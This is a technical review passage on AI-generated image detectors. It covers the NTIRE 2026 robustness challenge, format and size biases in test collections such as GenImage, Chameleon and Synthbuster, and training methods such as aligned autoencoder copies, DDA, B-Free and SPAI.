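A 2026 competition tested augmentation on a much larger scale. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 108,750 photographs and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The competition had 511 registrants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The organisers supplied training images from 20 open generators and kept most of the strongest newer models, including commercial ones, for validation and testing.

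Half of the test images went through one to five successive changes at random strengths. The changes included cropping, blur, JPEG compression, compression by neural networks, and attacks designed to remove watermarks. Photographs and generated images went through the same process, and some of the changes were absent from the training examples.

The organisers ranked teams by their AUC on the processed images. The last two columns of the table give the approximate detection rate for each AUC at a 5% false-alarm rate. This conversion assumes that the scores of photographs and generated images follow bell curves of equal width.

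| Team | AUC, unprocessed | AUC, processed | Approximate detection rate, unprocessed | Approximate detection rate, processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICV (1st) | 0.997 | 0.972 | 99% | 86% |
| Ant International (2nd) | 0.997 | 0.972 | 99% | 86% |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard (3rd) | 0.979 | 0.925 | 89% | 65% |
| vincentlc (5th) | 0.953 | 0.873 | 76% | 49% |
| Shallow Real (9th) | 0.995 | 0.834 | 98% | 39% |

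The best entries remained useful on badly damaged images, although under this assumption they would still miss about one in seven generated images. Shallow Real would have ranked third on unprocessed images alone, where it was almost as good as the winners, but it did far worse on processed ones.

All five teams, including Shallow Real, used augmentation, so augmentation alone does not explain the differences. Ant International prepared its training images at four levels of damage, from none to six changes in a row. The vincentlc team damaged every training image, and it did better than Shallow Real on processed images but worse on clean ones. This is consistent with heavy augmentation reducing accuracy on clean images somewhat, but the two teams also used different networks.

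TeleAI-TeleGuard trained on pairs, each consisting of a clean image x and a damaged version x̂. Its training objective was

L = L_CE(x, y) + 0.5 · L_KL(x, x̂) + 0.25 · L_MSE(f, f̂).

The first term penalises wrong labels y on the clean image. The second penalises differences between the predictions for the clean and damaged versions. The third penalises differences between their internal features, f and f̂, after a small extra network has corrected those of the damaged version. This directly trains the detector to give the same answer when an image is damaged. The team also added three kinds of damage resembling what it saw in the validation images, so part of the detector's robustness may be specific to the competition.

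Augmentation only partly explains the winning results. MICV trained six DINOv3 networks on millions of images, including some from commercial generators closely related to those in the test. Ant International combined two networks with seven billion parameters each and averaged their predictions over several altered versions of each image. Its system handles about 2.2 images per second on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, so screening a million uploads on one A100 would take more than five days.

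## How much of the reported accuracy comes from how test images were collected and stored?

On several widely used test collections, part of a detector's accuracy comes from differences in file format and image size between the photographs and the generated images. Compressing or resizing the images can remove these differences, but it also changes the images' spectra. If accuracy then drops, researchers can easily mistake the loss of a format or size cue for damage to the upsampling artifacts.

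### File format in GenImage

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, pointed out that GenImage's photographs are JPEG files, most of them saved at quality 96, while its generated images are PNG files, which store pixels without loss. They found similar mismatches in five other datasets, including those of Wang and colleagues (2020) and Ojha and colleagues, and the one Ricker and colleagues used to compare GANs and diffusion models. Wang and colleagues saved all their images as PNG, but most of the photographs had previously been JPEGs.

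In GenImage's standard test, researchers train a detector on one generator's images and run it on images from all eight. Grommelt and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 but compressed the test images. Average accuracy was 53.9% at quality 95, which is very light compression, and 50.6% at quality 80. Almost all the errors were generated images labelled as real.

Two different detectors would produce this result, each flagging any image that scores above 0. One starts at −2 and adds 4 if it finds an upsampling mark, while the other starts at 2 and subtracts 4 if it finds traces of JPEG compression.

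| Image | Score from the upsampling mark | Score from JPEG traces |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, JPEG | −2 | −2 |
| Generated image, PNG | 2 | 2 |
| Generated image after heavy compression | −2 | −2 |
| Photograph, never compressed | −2 | 2 |

Both detectors are perfect on the original collection, and both miss the compressed generated image. Only the uncompressed photograph separates them.

Grommelt and colleagues tested the detector trained on Midjourney images on FFHQ, a set of face photographs stored as PNGs. It classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real. After compression, this rose to 94.8% at quality 95, 98.9% at quality 90 and 100% at quality 60. Photographs contain no traces of generation for compression to remove, so the detector must have treated the effects of compression as a sign that a picture is real. It also used other evidence, since it was right about four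 in five of the uncompressed photographs.

### Image size in GenImage

GenImage's generated images come in only four sizes, 128, 256, 512 and 1024 pixels square, while most of its photographs are around 450 to 550 pixels on each side. The ResNet-50 detectors resize every input to 224 by 224 pixels, which shrinks a 450-pixel photograph by half but a 256-pixel image from GLIDE by only an eighth. A pattern at 1/8 cycle per pixel would move to about 1/4 in the photograph and 1/7 in the GLIDE image. The resized pixels therefore still contain evidence of the original size, even though the network never receives it.

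To test whether detectors rely on image size, Grommelt and colleagues sorted photographs by size and tested detectors on them that had been trained on images with equal compression. The detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the generated images in their training data. The BigGAN detector mostly failed on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, perhaps because its 512-pixel training images were about as large as most of the photographs.

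### Results after matching format and size

The researchers next removed the compression difference from the training set. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96, compressed an equal number of generated images at the same quality and retrained the detectors.

| Compression of test images | Accuracy, original training set | Accuracy, matched compression |
|---|---|---|
| Quality 95 | 53.9% | 67.2% |
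| Quality 80 | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Quality 60 | 50.6% | 55.1% |

The gain of 13 percentage points at quality 95 suggests that much of the original failure came from the format cue. But the retrained detectors still lost 12 points between quality 95 and quality 60, which is consistent with compression destroying traces left by the image generator.

Matching image size as well was practical only for the three generators with 512-pixel output (Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong). Grommelt and colleagues kept photographs with sides between 450 and 550 pixels and cropped all images to 450 pixels. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across the eight test generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. Accuracy for a second network, Swin-T, rose from 74.1% to 85.8%.

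Accuracy rose by 11 points on average, but the change varied between pairs of generators. Stable Diffusion detectors lost about 7 points on Wukong images, which are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, while the largest gain for any pair was 41 points. A dataset cue can thus inflate a detector's score on one generator and lower it on another. The average gain can't be attributed to format and size alone, because the new training set also balanced the subjects of the pictures, and the researchers compressed the PNG test images before running the retrained detectors on them.

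Matching compression alone slightly improved transfer between generators. This surprised the researchers, because every part of GenImage has the same format difference, so detectors that relied on it should have transferred well. They suggest that detectors without this cue have to learn marks that more generators share. Another possibility is that some diffusion models reproduce the JPEG traces in their training photographs. If so, the original detectors may have learned to tell real JPEG traces from one model's version of them.

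### Size in Chameleon and Synthbuster

Chameleon's designers collected its images from the web to make a harder, more realistic test. Pandey found that all 14,863 of its photographs are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of its 11,170 generated images is. Using width alone, a program that flagged any image not 500 pixels wide would catch 99.99% of the generated images with no false alarms. The designers describe images ranging from 720p to 4K, but no released photograph has a short side of 720 pixels or more. Pandey suspects that the files are fixed-width previews of the originals.

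To test whether detectors use this cue, Pandey gave each generated image the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph. This also meant resizing and JPEG-compressing the images, so Pandey made a control version with the same resizing factor and compression in which each image kept its own aspect ratio. The drop in performance from the original images to the control measures the effect of resizing and compression. The further drop from the control to the size-matched version measures the combined effect of removing the size cue and cropping the images to change their aspect ratios.

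The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate. RIGID is an untrained method that measures how much adding noise changes an image's features.

| Detector | Original | Size-matched | Lost to processing | Lost with the size cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 84.0% | 75.8% | 5.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Pandey's paired classifier | 49.2% | 37.6% | 11.0 points | Under 1 point |
| RIGID with DINOv3 | 29.5% | 15.0% | 10.9 points | 3.6 points |

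Most of SimLBR's 8.2-point loss came from processing, but without the control it would have looked like dependence on image size. These detectors resize or crop every image to a fixed square, which hides most of the size cue. A detector that uses an image's aspect ratio could still exploit the cue fully.

Synthbuster's photographs are more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than its generated images, and the result depends on how Pandey matched their sizes. The image-only classifier led SimLBR by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk but trailed it by 9.7 points when they were cropped.

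Pandey used the same generated images in both tests but reset the threshold each time to give 5% false alarms on the photographs. Shrinking the photographs averages neighbouring pixels, which removes much of the sensor noise, while cropping keeps the noise but shows only a small part of the scene. The threshold was higher with the cropped photographs, so the classifier's detection rate fell from 84.5% to 68.2%. SimLBR's rate changed by only 2.4 points. Because both methods alter the photographs used to set the threshold, the comparison has no single correct result.

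Hidden compression may also have affected this result. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), which introduced B-Free, used Synthbuster to avoid format bias. But *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) excluded Synthbuster's Adobe Firefly images because the PNG files turned out to contain JPEG images. With shrunken photographs, Pandey's classifier led SimLBR by 56.4 points on Firefly but trailed it by an average of about 2 points on the other eight generators. Its overall lead therefore depended on Firefly, the one generator with known hidden compression, though other differences may explain its success there.

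### Differences within a single format

A dataset can have a format bias even if every image is a JPEG. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,000 face photographs and 1,000 StyleGAN faces, all JPEGs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. A JPEG's header contains a quantisation table, which lists the rounding step for each frequency. In a sample of 250 files from each group, all the photographs had one table and all the generated faces had another. The steps added up to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces, so the photographs had been rounded much more coarsely. The header alone would separate the two groups in this sample, and a detector that receives only pixels can still respond to the effects of the rounding.

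The best detector in this study had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces but only 0.456 on a separate set of 80 screenshots, an imprecise estimate with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.59. It may have failed because the subjects and generators were unfamiliar. It may also have lost a compression cue, because screen capture processes real and generated images alike. Singh and colleagues did not re-encode the real and generated faces identically and score them again, which would help to separate the two explanations.

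Saving every image again with the same settings, the obvious remedy, can create a new cue. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a collection with photographs in WebP, another compressed format, and generated images in JPEG. Saving everything as JPEG would compress the generated images twice on the same grid of blocks and the photographs only once. A detector could then learn to use double JPEG compression as a sign that an image is generated. Grommelt and colleagues raise a similar objection to random JPEG augmentation, which compresses existing JPEG photographs a second time but PNG images only once.

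The same problem may affect *AIGI-26*. Ding and colleagues took their photographs from LAION, a collection of web images, and re-encoded both the photographs and the generated images as JPEGs. Many of the photographs had probably been JPEGs already, while at least some of the generated images had not. This difference would be present in both the training and test images, so the 88.5% accuracy of the researchers' own detector may not come entirely from traces left by image generators.

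Frozen pretrained networks can also respond to such cues. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to recognise objects after linking particular JPEG settings to particular kinds of object. The stronger the link, the more information the network's features contained about JPEG settings, and also about resizing and the camera. Weaker links of this kind exist in ordinary photograph collections. The researchers argue that the resulting sensitivity to fine pixel traces partly explains why some pretrained networks are good at detecting generated images.

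### Telling a lost mark from a lost dataset cue

*Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports a test that changed only the generated PNG images, saving them as JPEGs at quality 96. Accuracy fell for three existing detectors, from 94.8% to 50.2% for SAFE, from 88.4% to 53.1% for CO-SPY, and from 82.3% to 67.5% for Effort. The paper's own detector lost only one point. Upsampling stripes can survive compression this light in textured areas, so the largest falls probably came from losing a format cue. But the detectors may have relied on fainter marks of generation that the compression removed, and compressing only generated images cannot rule this out.

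Ricker, Fischer and Quiring propose measuring the effect on photographs and generated images separately. If a detector gives image x a score C(x) between 0 and 1, the score shift caused by a change T is

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

If compression destroys evidence, the scores of both groups should move towards the middle, with photographs' scores rising on average and generated images' scores falling by a similar amount. If the detector treats compression itself as evidence, the two shifts do not cancel, and both groups' scores may move in the same direction.

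The researchers checked this reasoning on detectors with a known bias. They trained one on photographs compressed at quality 80 and uncompressed FLUX images. Further compression lowered its average score by 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated images. For a second detector, trained with the formats reversed, compression raised the scores by 0.62 and 0.25. A third detector, trained with random compression of both groups, had score changes of only +0.08 and −0.03. When the researchers compressed both groups of test images equally, the two biased detectors had similar accuracy despite their opposite biases.

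They then tested six published detectors on Synthbuster without the Firefly images. The table gives the average shift over JPEG qualities from 100 to 10.

| Detector | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| UniFD | +0.063 | −0.073 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 |
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 |

AIDE has a strong bias towards labelling compressed images as real. Compression even at quality 100 lowered its average score for photographs from 0.64 to 0.14. But its accuracy and AUC rose on average under compression, so a standard robustness test would not have revealed the problem. The best detector in Singh and colleagues' study was another version of AIDE, and the photographs in that study were more heavily compressed than the generated images. A similar bias could have improved its results on those faces.

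The method works less well when a detector already scores photographs close to 0, because those scores have little room to fall. A bias towards "real" would then mainly lower the scores of generated images, which could be mistaken for a loss of evidence.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found another case in which compression seemed to help. They used 1,500 images from GenImage to test a method that measures how much an image changes when an autoencoder copies it. In one version, compression at quality 50 raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762, which they attribute to GenImage's format bias. When they saved every image at quality 95 beforehand, the rise halved, from 0.022 to 0.011. This step changed the AUC before further compression by only about 0.01, so the format difference had mainly distorted the robustness measurement.

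The remaining rise came almost entirely from BigGAN images, which the method enlarged from 128 to 512 pixels. Another version of the method had an AUC of 0.911 on BigGAN with this enlargement but 0.528 at the original size. Most of that version's apparent success on BigGAN therefore depended on enlarging the images.

Some studies control for differences in image compression from the start. For example, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* applies the same JPEG compression to every image. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed photograph collections. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) retrained its detector entirely on PNG files and found that it performed consistently well on PNGs and on JPEGs at qualities 95 and 75. This is good evidence that the detector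 does not depend on the usual JPEG-versus-PNG difference, provided that the PNG photographs had not previously been JPEGs.

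## Can training make detectors rely on cues that last?

Training can remove particular shortcuts, and several methods have made detectors much better on new generators. Each method also affects which cue the detector learns instead. Pairing photographs with their autoencoder copies removes differences in subject and size, but leaves the decoder trace as the main cue to learn. Features from large pretrained networks are more reliable after heavy processing, but detectors that use them miss most autoencoder copies and many small edits.

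### Pairing each photograph with its copy

In aligned training, every "generated" training image is a copy of one of the real photographs. Zhang and colleagues' AutoGAN was a forerunner. *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, by Rajan, Ojha and colleagues, applies the idea to latent diffusion. They passed 179,257 photographs through LDM's autoencoder and trained a ResNet-50 to separate the photographs from the copies. Skipping the slow diffusion process cut the computation needed to produce the training images about tenfold.

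The earlier calculation of training signals shows why pairing works. At the start of training, the prediction error is 0.5 for every image, but it raises a cue's weight for generated images and lowers it for photographs. If a photograph and its generated copy both contain a cue of strength c, the two signals of 0.5c cancel. The detector therefore learns nothing from subject or size, which the two images share, but it can still learn from a trace found only in the copy.

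Corvi's detector is a close comparison because it has the same network and training recipe, but it learned from images that LDM generated at 256 by 256 pixels. Many of its training photographs were larger, and the recipe cropped and resized everything to 256 pixels, so only photographs were shrunk. When Rajan and colleagues shrank generated images, the detector's scores soon fell towards "real", and when they enlarged photographs, the scores rose towards "generated". The aligned detector's scores were much steadier, although extreme shrinking still lowered them.

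Playground is a latent diffusion model with a much larger diffusion network than LDM's. Corvi's detector caught 82.1% of its images, and the aligned detector caught 94.9%. After random compression, blur, resizing and colour changes, the rates fell to 24.3% and 61.3%. The aligned detector reached 76.4% when each training batch also contained both members of a pair, cropped and altered in the same way.

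The researchers then replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract pictures drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these pictures and their copies caught at least 98% of unprocessed images from each of six groups of latent diffusion generators. Its training set contained no photographs or fully generated images, so it must have learned mostly from the decoder trace. It also wrongly flagged 15% of photographs, compared with less than 1% for a detector trained on photographs and their copies.

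A detector trained this way is limited by the decoder that made its training copies. The best aligned version detected only 25.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose autoencoder has a different design. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) also reports that training on one autoencoder's copies works for generators that use that autoencoder but transfers poorly to others.

Pairing doesn't remove every dataset cue either. Some of the training photographs had traces of WebP compression, which the autoencoder did not reproduce in the copies. The detector learned to treat those traces as a sign of a real photograph, so compressing a generated image with WebP could make the detector classify it as real.

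### Matching the fine detail

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found a similar problem with JPEG. Compression had removed fine detail from their photographs, and the autoencoder's copies contained more high-frequency content than the originals. This is consistent with the loss of sensor noise described earlier, because JPEG had probably removed much of that noise already and a decoder can add its own texture. SAFE, a detector that relies on fine detail, flagged 93% of plain copies but only about 0.5% of copies whose high frequencies the researchers had matched to the photographs.

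Their method, DDA, prepares each training copy in three steps:

1. An autoencoder copies the photograph.
2. A cosine transform splits both pictures into frequencies, and the photograph's high frequencies replace those of the copy.
3. The result is blended with the photograph, pixel by pixel: blended image = r · photograph + (1 − r) · copy.

The share r varies at random. If a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 108 in the copy, an r of 0.25 gives 106. The label remains "generated", so the detector has to recognise a weakened trace.

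The best threshold for the second step was half the frequency range. The copy then contributes only waves below about 1/4 cycle per pixel in both directions, which removes the two-pixel stripes left by a decoder's last doubling. Chen and colleagues suggest that the detector learns an upsampling artifact common to many generators. If so, the artifact must have a coarser part, such as a pattern that repeats every eight pixels. They did not erase the remaining peaks to test this.

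The training set contained about 11,800 photographs and an equal number of copies made with Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. Compared with training the same network on plain copies, DDA raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on GenImage and from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster. It also raised the detection rate on FLUX images from 64% to 87%. The researchers had compressed GenImage's generated images to match its photographs.

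DDA also worked on generators without an autoencoder. Its accuracy on BigGAN was 95.8%, while Rajan and colleagues' detector was at chance. *Simplicity Prevails* later tested the released DDA detector and found 74.1% accuracy on BigGAN, so the result may depend on how researchers prepare the images. Even the lower figure is hard to explain by the trace of one autoencoder. Training on weak, closely matched differences may also teach the detector more general signs that pixels came from a neural network.

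DDA did worst on Chameleon, with 74.3% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the heavy processing of that collection's images. They also noticed that some smartphone photographs have artifacts like those of generated images, probably because phones now use AI to enhance pictures. Pairing cannot solve this problem, because it assumes that the original photograph is free of such artifacts.

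### Regenerating and editing the photographs

For B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues wanted training images that had also been through the diffusion process. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* describes how they gave each photograph to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model with nothing marked for replacement, and the model regenerated the picture with the same content. They made further versions by replacing an object with another of the same or a different category.

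For each of these three versions, they also made a copy with the original pixels restored outside the object. This produced six generated images for each of 51,517 photographs, or 309,102 in total. In half of them, most of the picture is untouched, so a trace spread over the whole image is not enough to identify them. This probably helps explain why B-Free performed better than DDA when researchers restored the background of edited photographs.

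The researchers compared several training sets, with results averaged over ten test sets. All versions used random blur and JPEG compression in training.

| Generated images in the training set | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies | 94.6% | 80.7% |
| Autoencoder copies and inpainted images | 95.5% | 83.9% |
| Regenerated photographs | 94.7% | 81.4% |
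| Regenerated photographs, with same-category replacements | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same, with other-category replacements | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| The same, with more random processing | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Switching from captions to copies raised accuracy by 19 points but AUC by only one. Matching the content therefore mainly moved scores to the correct side of the threshold and did little to improve how the detector ranked images. The accuracy gain still matters to users who can't reset the threshold because they have no labelled images from a new generator.

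Guillaro and colleagues argue that diffusion leaves traces even at low frequencies, where the autoencoder leaves few, and their average spectra support this. But regeneration alone raised accuracy by less than a percentage point over plain copies, and most of the gain came from combining it with edited images.

On 1,400 versions of viral photographs and generated images, B-Free was still about 92% accurate many days after the first post, while most other detectors were below 70% after one day. Its designers expected it to fail on generators that work in a completely different way. Its near-total failure on Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2 in *DailyBench* may be an example, but nobody outside Google and OpenAI can say whether a different design is the cause.

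### Blurred photographs as controls

Because an autoencoder copy is usually smoother than its photograph, Pandey also trained on blurred photographs labelled as real. Pandey varied the width of the blur so that the blurred version had the same average squared pixel error as the copy, but only the copy had passed through a decoder. All three versions were saved at the same JPEG quality, so the detector could not use compression to tell them apart.

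The control mattered even more for the paired classifier than for the image-only one. Without it, the paired classifier's false-alarm rate on degraded GenImage photographs rose from 4.0% to 39.9%. But its detection rate on ordinary GenImage images was also 8.6 percentage points higher without the control. Some of those detections must therefore have relied on smoothness, which would also lead the classifier to flag a slightly out-of-focus photograph. The drawback of the control is that it makes blurred generated images easier to miss.

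### Learning what photographs look like

Another approach is to model photographs instead of generators, since a description of real images might not become outdated with each new generator. Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning*, built the detector SPAI around a network trained to fill in missing frequencies in 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Each photograph had either its low or its high frequencies removed. The cutoff was about 0.07 cycles per pixel, so the high frequencies included all the usual upsampling peaks, which start at 1/8 cycle per pixel.

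SPAI passes three versions of an image through the network: the whole image, its low frequencies and its high frequencies. At each of 12 layers, it measures how similar the internal features are for each pair of versions, rather than directly comparing a predicted spectrum with the actual one. The mean and spread of these similarities across the image give 3 × 2 × 12 = 72 numbers. The network should relate the parts of a photograph's spectrum to one another more successfully than those of a generated image, so the similarities should differ between the two. SPAI also records a summary of the image's features, because high-frequency similarities mean little in a picture with almost no fine detail.

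SPAI's frequency-predicting network was trained only on photographs, but the classifier that uses the similarities to classify images was trained on 180,000 photographs and 180,000 latent diffusion images, the same collection used to train Corvi's detector. SPAI can therefore learn traces specific to latent diffusion, which may be why it flagged 61% of autoencoder copies in the tests by Nebioglu and colleagues.

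SPAI's mean AUC over 13 generators was 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for the next best detector. Removing the similarities lowered SPAI's mean to 71.0%, while replacing its frequency-predicting network with CLIP lowered it only to 87.6%. SPAI did worst on Stable Diffusion 3 (75.9%) and Flux (83.0%). If the scores of real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 75.9% catches about 26% of generated images when it wrongly flags 5% of real ones.

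Karageorgiou and colleagues argue that the spectra of photographs change only slowly, as technology develops. Chen and colleagues suspect that smartphone pictures are enhanced with AI. If so, the enhancement could speed up that change, and a detector that models older photographs would then mistake more new ones for AI-generated images.

### Adding features from large pretrained networks

Networks such as DINOv3, pretrained on huge collections of web images, produce features that describe objects, layout and other large-scale properties. These properties can survive processing that destroys the decoder trace. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues for using both fine detail and large-scale properties. Some of its GPT-4o examples have flaws in texture and edges that only fine-grained features can reliably expose, while others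 have inconsistent content that is easier to detect from the whole image.

Pandey combined the paired classifier with SimLBR, which relies more on content, to test how much the two kinds of evidence add to each other. Pandey rescaled each detector's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on photographs, then added the two scores.

Suppose the two detectors' scores on photographs follow independent bell curves. At a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is 1.64 for either detector alone and 2.33 for the sum. Both detectors miss a generated image that scores 1.2 on each, but its combined score of 2.4 exceeds the threshold for the sum.

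| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | SimLBR | SimLBR with the paired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 85.3% | 91.5% |
| Chameleon | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Synthbuster, shrunken photographs | 80.3% | 91.9% |
| Synthbuster, cropped photographs | 77.9% | 85.8% |

Combining any two imperfect detectors might improve results, so Pandey also combined SimLBR with a second classifier that uses the same DINOv3 features. This did not improve results on GenImage or Chameleon, which suggests that the decoder trace provided evidence SimLBR lacked. False alarms on degraded photographs did not rise.

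Adding a weak detector to a strong one can also make the combination miss images that the strong one detects alone. On Synthbuster's GLIDE images, which have no autoencoder trace, the combination lowered SimLBR's detection rate from 74.9% to 62.8%. On Chameleon, the gain disappeared at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the combination's detection rate was 74.3% and SimLBR's alone was 75.6%.

### Fine traces or general features?

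Researchers disagree about whether to keep refining the detection of fine traces or to rely on what large networks have already learned. *Simplicity Prevails* favors the second approach. Its linear probes, trained without augmentation, did well on web images but missed most autoencoder copies.

The strongest evidence for this position comes from AIGI-Now, a collection of images from nine recent generators. One version matches file formats and keeps fine traces, while the other degrades the images heavily to destroy those traces. Averaged over the nine generators, DDA was about 83% accurate on the first version and a probe on DINOv3 about 84%. On the degraded version, DDA fell to about 57% and the probe reached 89%. In a separate test on pictures recaptured from screens or prints, the probe caught 64.7% of generated images and DDA caught 29.8%.

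These results show that the probe uses coarser cues than DDA does, but they do not show that it detects whether a scene is invented. It might recognise the typical lighting, colours or style of popular generators. *Simplicity Prevails* attributes the probes' success largely to generated images in the networks' training data. In two recent networks trained on images and captions, pictures from social media and online forums matched the phrase "AI generated" better than any other phrase tested. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) uses such links between images and phrases. It starts a classifier from the network's representations of "AI generated" and "a real photo", then adjusts it on labelled images.

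The paper also compared two versions of DINOv3. A probe on the version trained on web images detected 89.5% of Chameleon's generated images, while a probe on the version trained on satellite images detected 12.1%. But the satellite images also lacked faces, rooms and ordinary objects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of including generated images in training. SigLIP 2 is a partial counterexample. Its training data dates from 2022 and the model shows no clear link to "AI generated", yet a probe on it averaged 82.2% on the four web collections, compared with 63.6% for DINOv2.

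The best evidence for refining traces comes from PRL, by Wang, Li and colleagues, which trains on DDA's pairs. PRL makes two pictures, each mixing patches from a photograph and its copy, and compares their scores patch by patch. A large network combines information from the whole picture, so a patch's score can change even if the patch does not. If scores rise by 3 on average where a patch from the copy has replaced one from the photograph, and by 1 where the photograph's patch remains, PRL treats the difference of 2 as the effect of the replacement. Training increases this difference, which makes the detector respond to the trace in each patch.

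PRL averaged 96.4% balanced accuracy on eight standard collections and 93.7% on three collections of web images. The latter is close to the DINOv3 probe's average on a different set of web collections. These results provide no evidence that fine traces are useless for detection on the web.

PRL's results also cast doubt on one argument against specialised training. *Simplicity Prevails* rebuilt DDA on DINOv3, measured only 57.2% accuracy on GenImage, and concluded that specialised designs restrict what a modern network can do. Yet PRL also combines DDA's pairs with DINOv3, and it reached 96.8% on GenImage. The low score is therefore probably due to the particular combination tested in *Simplicity Prevails*, not to a general conflict between aligned training and modern networks.

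Adjusting a pretrained network's weights has given similarly mixed results. In *Simplicity Prevails*, light retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images lowered a DINOv3 detector's accuracy on Chameleon from 91.4% to as little as 71.8%. However, retraining all of DINOv2 on B-Free's training images gave 95.2% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for a linear probe. Guillaro and colleagues suggest that the final layer mostly describes content, which their matched training images hold constant. Retraining on one generator's images can replace broad features with a narrow cue, but a frozen final layer may discard the trace that training on matched images is meant to teach.

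## What do these failures show about safety classifiers that use invisible cues?

Whether an upsampling mark is a shortcut depends on what a detector's user wants to know. The mark is good evidence that an image passed through a particular kind of decoder. It is much weaker evidence that a model invented the content, and weaker still that the image misleads anyone. Detectors usually report only that an image is "AI-generated", which users could take to mean any of these things.

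### What the mark is evidence of

A decoder's upsampling pattern is a legitimate cue that a picture came from that decoder, because the decoder produces the pattern whatever the picture shows. This differs from the example in Geirhos and colleagues, where grass is an unreliable sign of a cow because cows don't produce it. The upsampling pattern can still cause errors, because resizing and JPEG compression also leave regular patterns.

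If the goal is to tell whether a model invented the content, the same rule is a shortcut. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports that Corvi's detector flagged 91% of autoencoder copies and 89% of standard edits, compared with 1% of untouched photographs. Once a picture has been through the decoder, a flag gives almost no information about whether its content is real.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 pictures, and 1,000 of them contain false content that a latent diffusion model added. Some of the others have only passed through an autoencoder, which is harmless, and the rest are untouched photographs. At the rates above, the chance that a flagged picture contains false content depends on how many pictures have only passed through an autoencoder.

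| Harmlessly processed pictures | Total flags | Share of flagged pictures that passed through a decoder | Share of flagged pictures with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,780 | 65% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 6,380 | 85% | 14% |

As harmless processing that uses decoders spreads, a flag from the same detector becomes weaker evidence that an image's content was invented, even as it becomes stronger evidence that the image passed through a decoder. This may already be happening, since Chen and colleagues found marks like those of generated images in some smartphone photographs.

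Even a detector that reliably identified generated images could not tell whether a picture misleads. According to *What’s the harm?* (2026), by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so most of its work concerns something else. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* gives examples of real footage that people had shared with false captions. A perfect detector of generated images would label that footage as real and give no warning.

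### The argument over using it

Forensic examiners have long relied on invisible traces, such as a camera's fixed noise pattern. An upsampling mark also has a known physical cause, and researchers can calculate where its peaks should appear. The mark does not depend on whether the scene looks plausible, which matters now that visible flaws are rare.

According to *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Rajan and colleagues go further and hold that a detector should ignore the features of real photographs and rely only on the artifacts of generators. Traces of JPEG compression could then no longer push a score towards "real".

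Detectors also become much less accurate when they can't use the decoder trace. Nebioglu and colleagues trained some networks on standard edits and others on edits with restored backgrounds. The table gives the networks' accuracy on both kinds of edit.

| Network | Training edits | Accuracy on standard edits | Accuracy on edits with restored backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard | 98.4% | 59.8% |
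| CLIP | Restored backgrounds | 68.8% | 75.3% |
| EfficientNet | Standard | 95.2% | 56.7% |
| EfficientNet | Restored backgrounds | 67.6% | 67.2% |

Training on an equal mixture gave 88.8% accuracy on standard edits and improved accuracy on restored backgrounds by 11.4 points over training on standard edits alone. But the best mixture reached only 69.4% on restored backgrounds, and 58.6% when the edits came from a model absent from training. Ten times as much training data added about 7.5 points. The researchers conclude that none of these detectors is suitable for use on edits from an unfamiliar model. For now, there are few alternatives to the decoder trace for detecting small edits.

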